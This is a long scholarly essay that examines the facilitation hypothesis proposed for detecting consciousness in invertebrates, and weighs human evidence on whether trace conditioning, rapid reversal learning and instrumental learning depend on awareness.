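# Testing invertebrates and artificial learners for consciousness with trace conditioning, reversal learning and cross-modal learning

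## The facilitation hypothesis and the tests it proposes

Some philosophers and scientists take three kinds of learning as possible signs of consciousness in animals that cannot speak: trace conditioning, reversal learning and cross-modal learning. The dispute is mostly about invertebrates (animals without a backbone), including bees, flies, crabs, octopuses and cuttlefish. "Consciousness" here refers to phenomenal consciousness, which means having states that it feels like something to be in. A person with toothache is in such a state, but nobody has been able to establish whether a bee with a burnt antenna is.

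Laboratory studies of human consciousness rely heavily on volunteers saying whether they saw a flash or heard a tone, as the philosophers Browning and Birch (2022) note in *Animal sentience*. Bees can't give such reports. Some human experiments use other signals in place of speech, such as pupil size, but it isn't safe to rely on these in other species because a signal that tracks experience in people may track something else in another animal.

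Scientists and philosophers disagree sharply about whether insects are conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness* cites the biologist Lars Chittka, who holds that bees qualify as conscious "with no less certainty than dogs or cats", and the philosopher Sean Allen-Hermanson, who regards them as "natural zombies" that run on well-adapted reflexes. In 2024 more than 500 scientists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. According to the encyclopedia's *Animal Consciousness*, they claimed "strong scientific support" for consciousness in mammals and birds, but only "a realistic possibility" of it in insects, decapod crustaceans such as crabs, and cephalopods such as octopuses. Researchers have no agreed method for determining whether animals in this second group are conscious.

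In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2020) sorted existing methods into theory-heavy and theory-neutral approaches. He argued that neither could settle the dispute over invertebrate consciousness, and proposed a "theory-light" approach between them.

### Theory-heavy and theory-neutral approaches

In the theory-heavy approach, scientists first complete a theory of human consciousness and then check which animals meet its conditions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended this order in the 1990s. Birch objects that the approach faces a "dilemma of demandingness", which he illustrates with two theories.

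According to the global workspace theory of the psychologist Bernard Baars and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, the human brain contains a mechanism that collects information from perception, emotion and memory and broadcasts it to many other systems, including those for speech, planning and reasoning. On this theory, a representation becomes conscious when it is broadcast. The evidence for the mechanism is fairly strong, because experimenters can compare brain activity when volunteers report seeing an image with activity when they fail to see the same image. But no other animal has the whole human network, with its links to language and to reasoning about other minds, so applying the theory to animals requires knowing how much of the network is needed for consciousness. If any broadcast network is enough, very simple robots are conscious, and if the whole human network is needed, only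 humans are. Human data do not show where the threshold lies between these extremes, and researchers could find it by studying animals only if they already knew which animals are conscious. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who emphasized this problem, thinks the theory is probably true and concludes that there is no fact of the matter to discover about consciousness in animals, whereas Birch concludes that the approach is at fault.

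The neuroscientist Björn Merker requires much less for consciousness, whose basis he locates in the midbrain, an evolutionarily old region beneath the cortex. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that the central complex, a structure on the midline of the insect brain, does the same job by modelling the moving animal in its surroundings. Insects could therefore meet Merker's condition. But the human evidence for that condition is open to doubt. Merker relied on children with hydranencephaly, who are born with severe damage to the cortex. They turn towards objects and seem to recognise their brothers and sisters, but they cannot report any experience, and most retain some cortical tissue that might explain their behaviour. Blindsight is also evidence against his view. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and an intact midbrain. They deny seeing anything in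 part of their visual field, yet guess better than chance about what is there. If their denials are true, a working midbrain is not enough for conscious vision.

So the condition with good evidence behind it is too demanding to apply to animals, and the one undemanding enough to apply to them is poorly supported. The problem seems not to be specific to these two theories, because the best human evidence consists of reports, and there is less of it the further a condition moves from creatures that can report. A defender of the theory-heavy approach might spread her confidence over several theories instead of picking one. But her verdict on bees would then depend on how much confidence she gave to theories like Merker's, and the human evidence provides little basis for deciding that.

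The theory-neutral approach argues from similarity, without relying on a theory of consciousness. Birch's example is the philosopher Michael Tye (*Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*, 2016), whose rule is "same effect, same cause". If a harmful stimulus makes a person and a crab behave alike, and a feeling of pain causes the person's behaviour, we may infer that pain causes the crab's behaviour too, unless there is a "defeater", a reason to think the crab's behaviour has a different cause.

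Without defeaters, the rule would justify inferring consciousness in far too many cases. A rat's spinal cord disconnected from the brain can learn to avoid a noxious stimulus, and so can the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Birch says it would be credulous to infer from this behaviour alone that the worm is conscious, though he does not insist that it isn't. Tye denies that lacking a cortex is a defeater, citing the same children with hydranencephaly on whom Merker relied. But an insect lacks much more than a cortex, and deciding which of these differences matter takes a theory of what consciousness requires. In *Animal Pain*, Allen (2004) had similarly complained that a critic of an argument from analogy can answer every similarity between humans and an animal with a difference, and that only an explanation of how the similarity is connected to consciousness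 can settle the dispute.

### What the hypothesis claims

Birch's theory-light approach makes a single assumption, the facilitation hypothesis. He proposes that consciously perceiving a stimulus "facilitates, relative to unconscious perception, a cluster of cognitive abilities" that the perceiver can apply to that stimulus.

Here, "facilitates" means that consciousness improves learning when all else stays fixed. Suppose people do a learning task with a tone that is always equally loud, and they sometimes hear it consciously and sometimes process it without hearing it consciously. If they learn faster or more reliably in the conscious case, consciousness facilitates that kind of learning. If the tone were also louder in the conscious case, the comparison could not show this, because the loudness might explain the difference.

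The claim that consciousness facilitates an ability is weaker than the claim that the ability requires it. Birch took the idea of facilitation from Shea and Frith (2016), *Dual-process theories and consciousness*. Researchers had spent years looking for a task that people can perform only with conscious perception, but for almost every candidate someone had found a plausible case of unconscious performance. Shea and Frith thought this unsurprising. They observe that books are easier to find when arranged by subject and author, but a patient reader can find any book on a disordered shelf. They add that consciousness can also get in the way, as when expert athletes perform worse because they attend to their own movements. The hypothesis therefore concerns certain abilities and not cognition in general. Because it doesn't say that these abilities require consciousness, an animal might manage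 any one of them without it, so a single success is weak evidence.

This is why Birch asks for a cluster. Shea and Bayne (2010) proposed the idea in *The Vegetative State and the Science of Consciousness* as a way to detect consciousness in brain-damaged patients who give no sign of it. They define a "nomological cluster" as a set of properties that occur together more often than chance would predict, so that finding some of them supports the inference to the others. Their model is hepatitis C, which doctors diagnosed and treated from a pattern of liver inflammation, medical history and the exclusion of other causes, well before anyone had identified the virus or had a decisive test. Bayne and Shea (2021) defended the strategy against objections. Birch wants the abilities to rise and fall together within one experiment, over an individual's growth and ageing, between individuals of one species,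 and between species. He assumes the facilitation hypothesis, whereas Shea and Bayne tried to manage without even that. They would also accept brain measurements of any sort, but Birch gives brain structure no significant role because invertebrate brains are built on such different plans.

The abilities are markers of consciousness, meaning that they make it more probable that a creature is conscious, as a fever makes influenza more probable. They are not sufficient conditions, which would guarantee that the creature is conscious. Birch avoids the dilemma of demandingness by not stating a sufficient condition, but as a result even the full set of abilities would not establish consciousness with certainty.

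Researchers disagree about what the absence of markers would show. *Can a marker approach exclude?* places Birch among those who hold that an organism without the markers is probably not conscious, while others think that nothing follows from their absence. In 2020, Birch made the milder claim that the case for an animal's consciousness is weak if it has only one or two of the abilities, which does not amount to a case against its consciousness.

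Birch argues that supporters of all currently popular theories of consciousness can accept the hypothesis. People who tie consciousness to the midbrain and people who tie it to the cortex can both agree that it helps with learning. They will disagree about which abilities belong on the list, but experiments on people can settle that.

### The abilities and how to mask a stimulus

All the proposed tests involve learning, and two of the terms used to describe them come from classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. A dog that hears the cupboard door before every meal learns to drool at the sound. The sound is the conditioned stimulus (CS), a signal that meant nothing to the dog at first. The food is the unconditioned stimulus (US), an event that matters to the dog without any training.

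In delay conditioning, the signal is still present when the important event begins. For example, if the pipes in a house start to rattle and are still rattling when the shower turns scalding, the bather soon learns to flinch at the rattle. In trace conditioning, the signal ends before the event begins, leaving a gap called the trace interval. For example, the pipes knock once and fall silent, and three seconds later the water scalds. Birch distinguishes partial from full trace conditioning. In the partial kind, the bather learns that scalding water follows the knock but not when, and so only grows wary. In the full kind, the bather also learns the timing and steps aside just before the hot water comes. Birch connects only full trace conditioning with consciousness, because he relies on human experiments in which people had to learn a well-timed blink before a puff of air.

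Allen had already identified trace conditioning as a promising lead in 2004. The people who learned it were those who could say afterwards how the tone and the puff were related in time. He reasoned that nobody can be explicitly aware of the relation between two stimuli without being conscious of the stimuli themselves. This step is needed because the facilitation hypothesis is about consciously hearing the tone, which is different from noticing that it predicts the puff. Allen claimed only that this was prima facie evidence.

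Reversal learning means discovering that a rewarded and an unrewarded signal have swapped roles. For example, an office has two vending machines, and only the left one works. Later the right one is repaired and the left one breaks, so the staff must learn to switch. In serial reversal, the roles keep swapping. Birch's candidate test is rapid reversal, within about a hundred trials, because the human experiment behind it doesn't rule out that people could adjust unconsciously over thousands of trials.

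Cross-modal learning links or transfers information between senses. For example, a person who has only seen a key can pick it out of a coat pocket by touch. Birch claims only that conscious perception makes such learning easier, and in 2020 he judged the human evidence inconclusive.

Masking is used broadly here to mean any procedure meant to stop conscious perception of a stimulus while leaving some unconscious processing of it. Experimenters want to produce roughly the condition of someone who is absorbed in a phone call and steps around a lamppost without noticing it. They can do this with a distracting task, or with backward masking, in which a second image follows the first so closely that the viewer never consciously sees the first.

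### The procedure

Put in order, the theory-light approach runs as follows.

1. Establish the link in humans. Experimenters present the same stimulus with and without conscious perception and find out which abilities improve with it. The list stays open: Browning and Birch add instrumental conditioning, in which a learner discovers that an action brings a result.
2. Find the abilities in the animal. They must be of the right kind, so that full trace conditioning counts for more than partial. Verbal report will be missing, and the aim is to find a substantial part of the cluster.
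3. Mask the stimulus. Experimenters try procedures that block conscious perception in people, or versions of them that suit the animal's senses.
4. Check that the abilities fail together. Trace conditioning, rapid reversal and cross-modal learning should all disappear under the mask, while delay conditioning and learning within a single sense survive.
5. Compare species. If the abilities belong together, an animal that has one of them should usually have the others, and lineages that evolved one should tend to have evolved the rest.

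The argument depends mostly on masking, because a critic can accept that bees pass all the tests in step 2 and still say they do it without experience. If masking also switches the abilities off together, in the pattern found in people, Birch thinks consciousness becomes the best explanation.

The same critic will ask how anyone can know that a mask has blocked conscious perception in an animal that cannot report what it saw. Birch answers that if a distractor abolishes the whole cluster in bees (trace conditioning, rapid reversal and cross-modal learning) but spares simpler kinds of learning, this is evidence both that the distractor blocked conscious perception and that the lost abilities depended on it. This is reasonable, but a bee that was tired or received only a faint signal would also fail the harder tasks first, so the pattern is weak evidence unless the spared tasks are about as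 hard as the lost ones. Holding all else fixed in this way is much harder with a bee than with a person.

Masking is hard to adapt even to animals closely related to humans. Backward masking has separated two kinds of visual processing in macaques, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no one has successfully adapted such visual methods to rodents. In 2020 Birch sided with neither camp, having found some evidence of the relevant abilities in bees but no evidence on whether masking affects them.

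### What the hypothesis rules out

This modest assumption still excludes some views, such as the view that conscious perception makes no difference to cognition, so that people could do everything just as quickly and reliably with stimuli they perceived unconsciously. The biologist T. H. Huxley held a sweeping version of this view in 1874. He observed that a frog with large parts of its brain removed still moved much as before, and concluded that consciousness has no effect on behaviour. William James replied in 1890 that pleasures and pains closely fit an animal's needs. If feelings had no effects, burning might as well feel delightful and breathing agonising, so natural selection can explain the fit only if feelings affect behaviour. Birch replies that people can report what they perceive consciously but not what they perceive unconsciously, which is difficult to explain if the experience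 plays no part in causing the report.

His reply does not rule out the narrower view that conscious perception makes accurate verbal report possible and does nothing else for cognition. That ability alone would be useful, because people who can tell one another what they see make better decisions as a group. Shea and Bayne offer one reason to doubt that consciousness and report are so closely linked. Patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected usually deny seeing objects on their left, yet they use information about those objects spontaneously and sensibly, which suggests that they perceive them consciously. Someone who holds the report-only view can reject that interpretation.

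Birch therefore bases his case on experiments. He points to three abilities other than speech that conscious perception seems to make easier in people: trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning and cross-modal learning. If those human results turned out to be wrong, a bee's success at the same tasks would provide no evidence about whether it is conscious.

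## Checking in humans that trace conditioning needs awareness

Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical-Conditioning and Brain Systems*, trained people to blink before a puff of air. They found that when a silent gap separated a sound from the puff, people learned only if they knew that the sound predicted the puff. The case for treating trace conditioning as a marker of consciousness rests largely on this result and on a follow-up a year later. Some critics think that people can learn across a gap without awareness. Others think that people need awareness for every kind of conditioning, including the delay conditioning that Clark and Squire considered unconscious. Either objection would change how to interpret a bee's success at trace conditioning.

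### The eyeblink experiments

The volunteers watched a silent film while a tone and a burst of white noise played from time to time. One sound predicted a puff of air to the eye and the other never did. Some volunteers were given a delay version and others a trace version, which had a silent gap of half a second to a second between the sound and the puff. People who learn the link start to blink just before the puff arrives.

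Some people blink often whichever sound they hear, so the experimenters scored each volunteer on the difference between how often they blinked early at the two sounds. Someone who blinks early at 50% of the predictive sounds and 15% of the others scores 35 points. After the session, the volunteers answered a questionnaire about how the sounds and puffs were related, and the experimenters used the answers to classify them as aware or unaware.

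The groups were small. *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Clark, lists seven aware and seven unaware people in the trace version, and only the aware ones learned. The delay version had seven aware people and three unaware ones, and both groups learned. Training lasted 120 trials. The charts of the scores stop at 50 points, so even good learners often failed to blink in time or blinked at the wrong sound.

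Four patients with amnesia also took each version. They learned the delay version but not the trace version. Such patients have damage around the hippocampus, which people need to remember facts and events they can put into words. Knuttinen and colleagues (2001) cite experiments in which animals also needed the hippocampus for the trace version, rabbits with a gap of half a second and rats with a gap of a quarter of a second. Clark and Squire concluded that the cerebellum and brainstem can manage delay conditioning automatically, while trace conditioning also draws on the memory system behind conscious knowledge.

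The 1998 experiment did not control who became aware, so perhaps the more attentive volunteers both noticed the rule and learned to blink, without the one causing the other. Clark and Squire therefore manipulated awareness in *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* (1999). Two groups of nine did a demanding second task during training. The trace group failed to learn, while the delay group learned normally. Eight other people, who heard the rule explained beforehand, did better than usual at trace conditioning. A last group heard the same explanation and then did the distracting task, and their trace conditioning was also impaired. This suggests that knowing the rule is not enough. Presumably they also needed to keep it in mind, or at least attend to the sounds, during the trials.

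Later work with Joseph Manns also supported this. In one experiment with a single sound, the researchers measured awareness after only ten trials. Among the 20 people on the trace version, those with higher awareness scores tended to blink more (a correlation of 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match). Awareness scores had almost no relation to blinking in the 20 people on the delay version (−0.13).

The follow-up I find most persuasive did not use a questionnaire, so it would be easy to overlook.

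The experiment relied on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one outcome the other is due. People heard a tone that was followed by a puff of air on half the trials, and before each trial they rated how likely a puff was. After several puffs in a row they expected none, even though the recent pairings should have strengthened the association between tone and puff. Their blinks followed the recent pairings rather than their expectations in the delay version, but followed their expectations in the trace version. Clark takes this to show that conscious knowledge is unnecessary for delay conditioning and important for trace conditioning.

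Birch notes that Knuttinen and colleagues, and later Bellebaum and Daum, also found that unaware people could not learn trace conditioning. However, Birch adds that Knuttinen and colleagues found that awareness helped with delay conditioning too.

### Learning across a gap without awareness

The most striking apparent counterexamples are people with severe brain damage. Bekinschtein, Shalóm and colleagues (2009), in *Classical conditioning in the vegetative and minimally conscious state*, tested trace conditioning in patients who could not report any awareness (22 of them, according to Live Science's *People in Vegetative State Can Learn*). Some were in a vegetative state, awake but with no sign of awareness, and others were minimally conscious, with occasional voluntary behaviour. A sound came before a puff of air to the eye. The patients' muscles tensed in anticipation, more strongly than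 after a control sound, and the tension grew as the puff approached.

Bekinschtein and colleagues accepted that trace conditioning needs awareness and inferred that the patients might be partly conscious. Droege, Schwob and Weiss (2021), in *Fishnition*, cite the same patients as a reason to doubt that trace conditioning needs consciousness. The learning alone does not show which reading is right, because each side assumes what the other disputes. Two other findings slightly favour the first reading. Healthy volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol did not learn, and the patients who learned more were more likely to recover. But propofol suppresses much besides consciousness, and a less damaged brain might both learn and recover better. *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* (2024) also lists reports of trace conditioning under anaesthesia, so the propofol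 result may not hold for every drug or dose.

Sleepers can also learn across a gap. In one experiment, researchers played tones to sleeping volunteers and then released smells into a nasal mask. Shampoo or deodorant followed one tone, and rotten fish or carrion followed another. People take bigger sniffs of pleasant smells than of unpleasant ones, even when asleep. Later that night the researchers played the tones alone. Among 20 sleepers whose recordings showed no waking during the early pairings, breaths were about 102% of normal volume after the tone paired with pleasant smells and about 94% after the other tone. The volunteers who slept through every pairing said in the morning that they knew of no sounds or smells.

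This is good evidence that people can learn such a link without remembering it afterwards, but weaker evidence that they learned it without consciousness. People have experiences in dreams and forget most of them, and the researchers could not rule out that part of the brain woke briefly. The sniffs showed that the sleepers had linked tone and smell, but not that they had learned the timing, which Birch's full trace conditioning requires.

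Experiments with masked signals seem closer to what the animal test needs, since the volunteers are awake and the experimenters try to hide the signal itself. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for unaware fear conditioning* (Mertens and Engelhard, 2020) covers 41 experiments in which researchers had tried to hide the link between a signal and something unpleasant, such as an electric shock. Most measured fear by changes in how well the skin conducts electricity. In 25 of the 41, the researchers concluded that people could learn to fear a signal without awareness, at least under some conditions.

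Among the trace experiments on their list, nearly all those that found learning without awareness used pictures of hostile faces, snakes or spiders. None of the experiments with tones found it. Evolution may have prepared people to learn about certain dangers unconsciously, in which case the finding that trace conditioning with neutral sounds needs awareness would still stand. However, Mertens and Engelhard found no statistical difference between frightening and neutral signals, so the pattern is only suggestive.

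They also doubt that the effect is real. The average effect was medium-sized (0.49 on a standard scale), but small experiments reported larger effects than big ones, as happens when failures go unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.33. A real effect should also produce more very low p-values than borderline ones, but of the 20 significant results, 9 were clearly significant and 11 were borderline. The better experiments were less likely to report learning without awareness.

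*Rapid Amygdala Responses during Trace Fear Conditioning without Awareness* (2014) shows how hard such results are to interpret. Volunteers saw masked faces, and their expectations of shock did not differ between the faces that predicted it and those that didn't. When the researchers later showed the faces again, their first comparison found no sign of learning in either expectations or skin responses. They suspected that the order of the pictures had obscured the learning, so they examined that next. They may have been right, but an effect that appears only after a further analysis needs to be replicated.

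Animals without most of their brains can be conditioned too. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (2022) lists examples of this in cats, rabbits and guinea pigs that had lost their forebrains, and even in isolated spinal cords. The cats slowly learned that one tone predicted a shock and another did not, and then learned the reverse. The review presents these as cases of simple conditioning, so they are stronger evidence against the view that all conditioning needs consciousness than against the claim that trace conditioning does.

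If some people do learn across a gap unconsciously, the facilitation hypothesis could still be true, because it requires only that conscious perception make the learning easier. But a bee's success would be weaker evidence of consciousness, and the tester would need to know how much easier consciousness makes the task. If it made no difference, the tester would have to remove trace conditioning from the list.

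### Whether delay conditioning needs awareness too

More experiments support the opposite objection, that delay conditioning also needs awareness. In *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* (2011), Lovibond and colleagues twice followed Clark and Squire's procedure and found that only aware people learned, in both trace and delay conditioning.

One reply was that telling two sounds apart might itself use conscious memory, and that a single sound would be a purer test. But with a single sound nearly everyone notices the rule. Weidemann, Lovibond and colleagues (2013), in *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, therefore hid the rule from 166 students. They told the students that the experiment was about hearing. On each trial they played spoken letters at different volumes, then a tone, and the students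 had to say which letter matched the tone's volume. Fifty tones came with a puff. To disguise the connection, another 25 puffs came without a tone. In the delay version the tone lasted 1.35 seconds and overlapped the puff. In the trace version it lasted a quarter of a second, with a second of silence before the puff, so the time from the start of the tone to the puff was the same in both.

About 69% of the students answered at least four of five questions correctly and were counted as aware. Aware students learned better than unaware ones, and this advantage did not differ between delay and trace conditioning. The unaware students showed a slight tendency to learn, which narrowly missed significance. The tendency shrank when the researchers counted only students with two or fewer correct answers as unaware. The students had also pressed a button whenever they expected a puff, which let the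 researchers estimate when 79 of them became aware. The difference in blinking between trials with and without the tone grew after that point.

Research on fear supports the same conclusion. In *Contingency Awareness and Fear Conditioning*, Li, Menger and colleagues (2025) tested 895 people, varying the instructions, the senses involved and whether the volunteers had another task. Between 47% and 96% became aware of the link, depending on the conditions, and only aware people showed conditioned fear. This also weakens the case for unconscious trace conditioning with masked pictures, so the two objections to Clark and Squire partly undermine each other.

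Still, not every study finds that delay conditioning depends on awareness. In *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning and Awareness Revisited* (1997), how well 140 adults learned was unrelated to the awareness they reported. *Awareness and differential eyeblink conditioning* (2020) describes a test of 60 students who watched a silent film during delay conditioning. When the two sounds were a tone and white noise, aware and unaware students both learned. When the sounds were two fairly similar tones, aware students learned early and unaware students later. When the tones were almost alike, nobody learned, though 15 of the 20 students in that group knew the rule. Dividing each group of 20 by awareness left small samples, but the last result at least shows that knowing the rule does not guarantee conditioning.

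*Learning and Timing of Voluntary Blink Responses Match Eyeblink Conditioning* (2017) raises the possibility that awareness improves scores because people who know a puff is coming may blink on purpose. If so, aware people could outperform unaware ones in the delay version even though the underlying reflex needs no awareness. This would matter less for Birch's use of trace conditioning, because consciously hearing the sound still makes a deliberate, well-timed blink easier.

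Birch replies that if consciousness also helps with delay conditioning, this does not challenge the idea that it helps with trace conditioning. He is right, but his masking test relies on delay conditioning surviving the mask to show that the animal was awake, motivated and able to detect the signal. If delay conditioning also needs awareness, a successful mask should abolish both kinds of conditioning, and the tester would need another control, perhaps an unlearned reaction to the signal.

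Delay conditioning would also become a candidate marker of consciousness, and a great many animals can do it. Mertens and Engelhard are open to this, and suggest that animals may learn much as humans do, with awareness. But the brainless preparations make it hard to extend the human result that far. Either isolated spinal cords are conscious, or some nervous systems can form simple associations without consciousness, even if healthy people rarely do.

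### How questionnaires misclassify people

Much of this dispute is about who counts as unaware. *Awareness and differential eyeblink conditioning* is a good example of the usual method. After training, the students said how many different tones they had heard and which was high and which was low. They then judged true-or-false statements about the tones and the puffs, and marked on a diagram when the puff had come. To count as aware, they needed a score of at least 12 and a correct diagram.

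People may know the rule during training but forget it before the questions, or they may use a rule that the questions don't cover. Mertens and Engelhard give the example of someone who noticed "a long, slim object" before each shock and truthfully denies having seen a snake. The cut-off also affects how many people count as unaware. In one fear experiment they discuss, 8 of 10 people counted as unaware under the original cut-off, but only 4 did under a more lenient definition of awareness.

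A subtler error arises even with a sensible cut-off, because every questionnaire score is partly luck. Suppose ten people know the rule vaguely, and three happen to answer badly. An experimenter who selects the low scorers will call those three unaware, but their blinks may still reflect what they know. This is an example of regression to the mean, in which people chosen for an extreme score on one measure tend to look less extreme on another. A second, independent measure of awareness would help catch such cases.

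All these errors make aware people look unaware, which makes their learning look unconscious. This weakens Clark and Squire's finding on delay conditioning, where misclassifying one or two of the three unaware volunteers could have changed the result. It weakens their finding on trace conditioning much less, because aware people misclassified as unaware should have made the unaware group learn, and it didn't. Someone could also be misclassified as aware if they worked out the rule only while reading the questions.

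Asking people during training avoids forgetting, but it draws their attention to the puff and may make them aware. It also does not distinguish between knowing that a puff is coming and knowing that the tone predicts it.

### Hearing a sound and knowing what it predicts

Even a perfect questionnaire would have measured contingency awareness (knowing that the tone predicts the puff) rather than conscious hearing of the tone, which is what matters for the facilitation hypothesis. *In the Blink of an Eye* (2012) notes that researchers in this debate define consciousness as contingency awareness, so it is easy to misread their conclusions as covering more than that awareness.

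People can consciously perceive a signal without noticing what it predicts. In *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, Weidemann and colleagues (2016) gave people two reaction-time tasks that forced them to attend to the stimuli, then mixed the tasks so that a picture from one predicted an air puff from the other. Many people responded to the picture throughout but never noticed the connection and did not learn to blink, so conscious perception of the signal was not enough for learning. Telling people about the connection greatly increased both awareness and blinking.

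Clark and Squire's distracted volunteers may have been in the same position. Nothing suggests the sounds were too faint for them to hear. Birch describes a different experiment from theirs when he writes that presenting a tone subliminally appears to prevent trace conditioning but not delay conditioning.

Allen infers that people who know the relation between the stimuli are conscious of the stimuli themselves. This inference could link the human result to consciousness of the stimuli, but it makes the result depend on a kind of knowledge that bees may not have. A bee might consciously hear or smell a signal without knowing anything, in the relevant sense, about what it predicts.

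In a 2006 experiment included in Mertens and Engelhard's review, Knight and colleagues tested this more directly by varying whether people heard the tone. They adjusted the loudness of tones around the point where each of 26 people could just detect them, and paired the tones with loud noise. When people did not detect the tone, their skin responses showed learning in the delay version but not in the trace version. This is the pattern Birch needs. But the sample was small, and detected tones were probably louder on average than undetected ones, so loudness may explain part of the difference.

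Droege and colleagues think attention explains more than consciousness does. They argue that simple mechanisms can link two events across a short gap, and that Clark and Squire's unaware volunteers failed because they were concentrating on the film and shutting out the sounds. They conclude that success at trace conditioning is a poor test of consciousness in animals, and that it is a better sign if an animal normally learns across a gap but fails when a task absorbs its attention. Their explanation fits the failure of the group that knew the rule but was distracted. It also makes masking by distraction harder to interpret, because a distractor that stops a bee from learning may have removed attention without removing conscious perception.

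### What a tester may assume

A tester may assume that healthy, awake people who are busy with something else rarely learn to time a blink across the gap between a sound and an air puff unless they know that the sound predicts the puff. Both sides of the dispute over delay conditioning accept this, and the likely errors in the questionnaires would tend to hide a link between awareness and learning rather than create one. The assumption is safest for neutral signals such as tones, and it doesn't extend to sleepers or patients, whose consciousness is in question.

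She should not assume that unconscious people could have learned delay conditioning, or that the eyeblink studies compared heard with unheard sounds. She can keep trace conditioning on the list of candidate abilities, but with less weight than its frequent use in arguments about insects suggests. If she masks the signal, she needs evidence other than delay conditioning that the animal still detected it.

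## Checking in humans that reversal and cross-modal learning need awareness

The eyeblink experiments mostly measured whether people knew what a sound predicted. Researchers who study reversal and cross-modal learning have more often hidden the signal itself, which is closer to what the facilitation hypothesis is about. But they usually hide a picture or sound by making it briefer, fainter or quieter, and people might learn less from a weak signal whether or not they are conscious of it.

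### When the arrows start pointing the wrong way

Birch's evidence on rapid reversal comes from *Learning Rapidly about the Relevance of Visual Cues Requires Conscious Awareness* (Travers, Frith and Shea, 2017). Twenty-eight people watched for an X on the left or right of a screen and pressed the button on the same side as fast as they could. Just before each X, a double arrow pointed left or right. For half the experiment, the arrow stayed up for 400 milliseconds, long enough to see easily. For the other half, it stayed up for 33 milliseconds, and then a mask of both arrows superimposed covered it.

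Each half had two blocks of 100 trials. The arrow pointed to the correct side 75% of the time in one block and 25% of the time in the other, where the best choice was the side it pointed away from. Nobody told the volunteers when the rule changed, and the order of the blocks varied from person to person.

The researchers measured how much slower people were when the arrow pointed away from the X. Masked arrows slowed them by about 9 milliseconds on average, so people were processing arrows they couldn't see, but this effect was about the same in both blocks. Visible arrows had a clear effect in the block where they were usually right and no detectable effect in the block where they were usually wrong. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than its rival, and values above 3 conventionally count as substantial evidence. The Bayes factor was 52 in favour of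 learning from visible arrows and 3.3 against learning from masked ones.

The masking seems to have worked. In a check afterwards, people got the direction of the masked arrows right exactly half the time, and said they were guessing.

Even with visible arrows, though, people showed only the first half of a reversal, in that they stopped following arrows that had become misleading. A bee that abandons one flower and switches to another shows both halves. If people had also learned to expect the X on the opposite side, they should have become faster when the arrow pointed away from it, and the data don't clearly show that. Birch describes the volunteers as learning the reversed association, which is a little more than the response times support.

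In a second experiment, people moved their eyes to the target instead of pressing a button, and the arrows' reliability shifted between 50%, 69% and 88% every 33 to 38 trials. Fourteen people saw the arrows clearly and relied on them more when they were more reliable. Another fourteen were shown masked arrows, which sped up their eye movements by the same amount regardless of reliability. The Bayes factor against learning in this group was about 22. The masking was less effective than in the first experiment, with people identifying 65% of the masked arrows. Travers and colleagues reply that any glimpses should have helped people learn, so their failure to do so is stronger evidence that this learning needs awareness.

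Both experiments test only rapid learning, and Travers and colleagues accept that people may also learn slowly from cues they don't see. Even simple networks of nerve cells can adapt gradually by strengthening the connections between cells that are active together. Medical Xpress' *Reward elicits unconscious learning in humans* (2009) describes an experiment in which researchers paired stimuli with rewards and adults improved at a visual skill without noticing the stimuli or the pairing. So if an animal needs a thousand trials to learn a reversal, this test gives little evidence that it is conscious.

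Other experiments with masked arrows make the evidence less clear. In *Follow the sign! Top-down contingent attentional capture of masked arrow cues*, masked arrows shifted people's attention when arrows were right 80% of the time overall, but not when they were right half the time. People may have learned how far to trust an unseen cue, but the experiments also used visible arrows, and people can apply what they learn from visible arrows to masked ones. Travers and colleagues avoided this problem by never mixing masked and visible arrows in a block.

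They also point out that masking the arrow hides the outcome too, because a person who doesn't see the arrow can't tell whether the X has confirmed or contradicted it. Perhaps people could learn from unseen cues if they could see the outcome, as a bee can when it finds sugar or none.

### Learning from rewards with unseen cues

Instrumental conditioning, which Browning and Birch add to the list of abilities, provides that feedback, because people see the result of each action. The best-known experiment seemed to count against including it. Pessiglione and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, masked two symbols so that people could not tell them apart. Pressing a button brought a reward after one symbol and a punishment after the other. People came to press more often after the rewarding symbol.

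Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, also found that people learned from unseen cues when they were attending to the place where the cue appeared, but not when the experimenters briefly drew their attention elsewhere. If they are right, this learning needs attention but not awareness, much as Droege and colleagues argue for trace conditioning.

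Later attempts found the opposite. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) tried to make the 2008 task more sensitive. According to Jurchiș (2023), they set the exposure time separately for each person, checked awareness on every trial, and found reliable evidence that unconscious learning was absent. That is stronger than failing to find learning, which may just mean that the data were too noisy. The group then ran a registered replication, in which researchers commit to their methods and analysis before collecting data. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists it in its atlas as a failed replication of the 2008 experiment, again with evidence for the absence of learning.

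Perhaps people learn something that their button presses are not sensitive enough to show. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, looked for such learning by measuring heart rate, which normally slows after a mistake, even before people can state the rule. They concluded that this slowing also requires awareness of the cue.

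Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, tested learning a response separately from using it. They concluded that people need to be aware of a cue to respond correctly to it, even when they have already learned about it. An experiment that masks the cue throughout could therefore miss learning, because people might learn something from the cue but be unable to act on it while it stays hidden. A better design masks the cue during training and unmasks it at the test.

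Ryan Scott, a co-author of most of this work, also led the main experiments reported as evidence that people can link sights and sounds they aren't aware of, so these failures come from a laboratory that has also reported unconscious learning. Still, a replication by an independent group would add more than another experiment from the same one.

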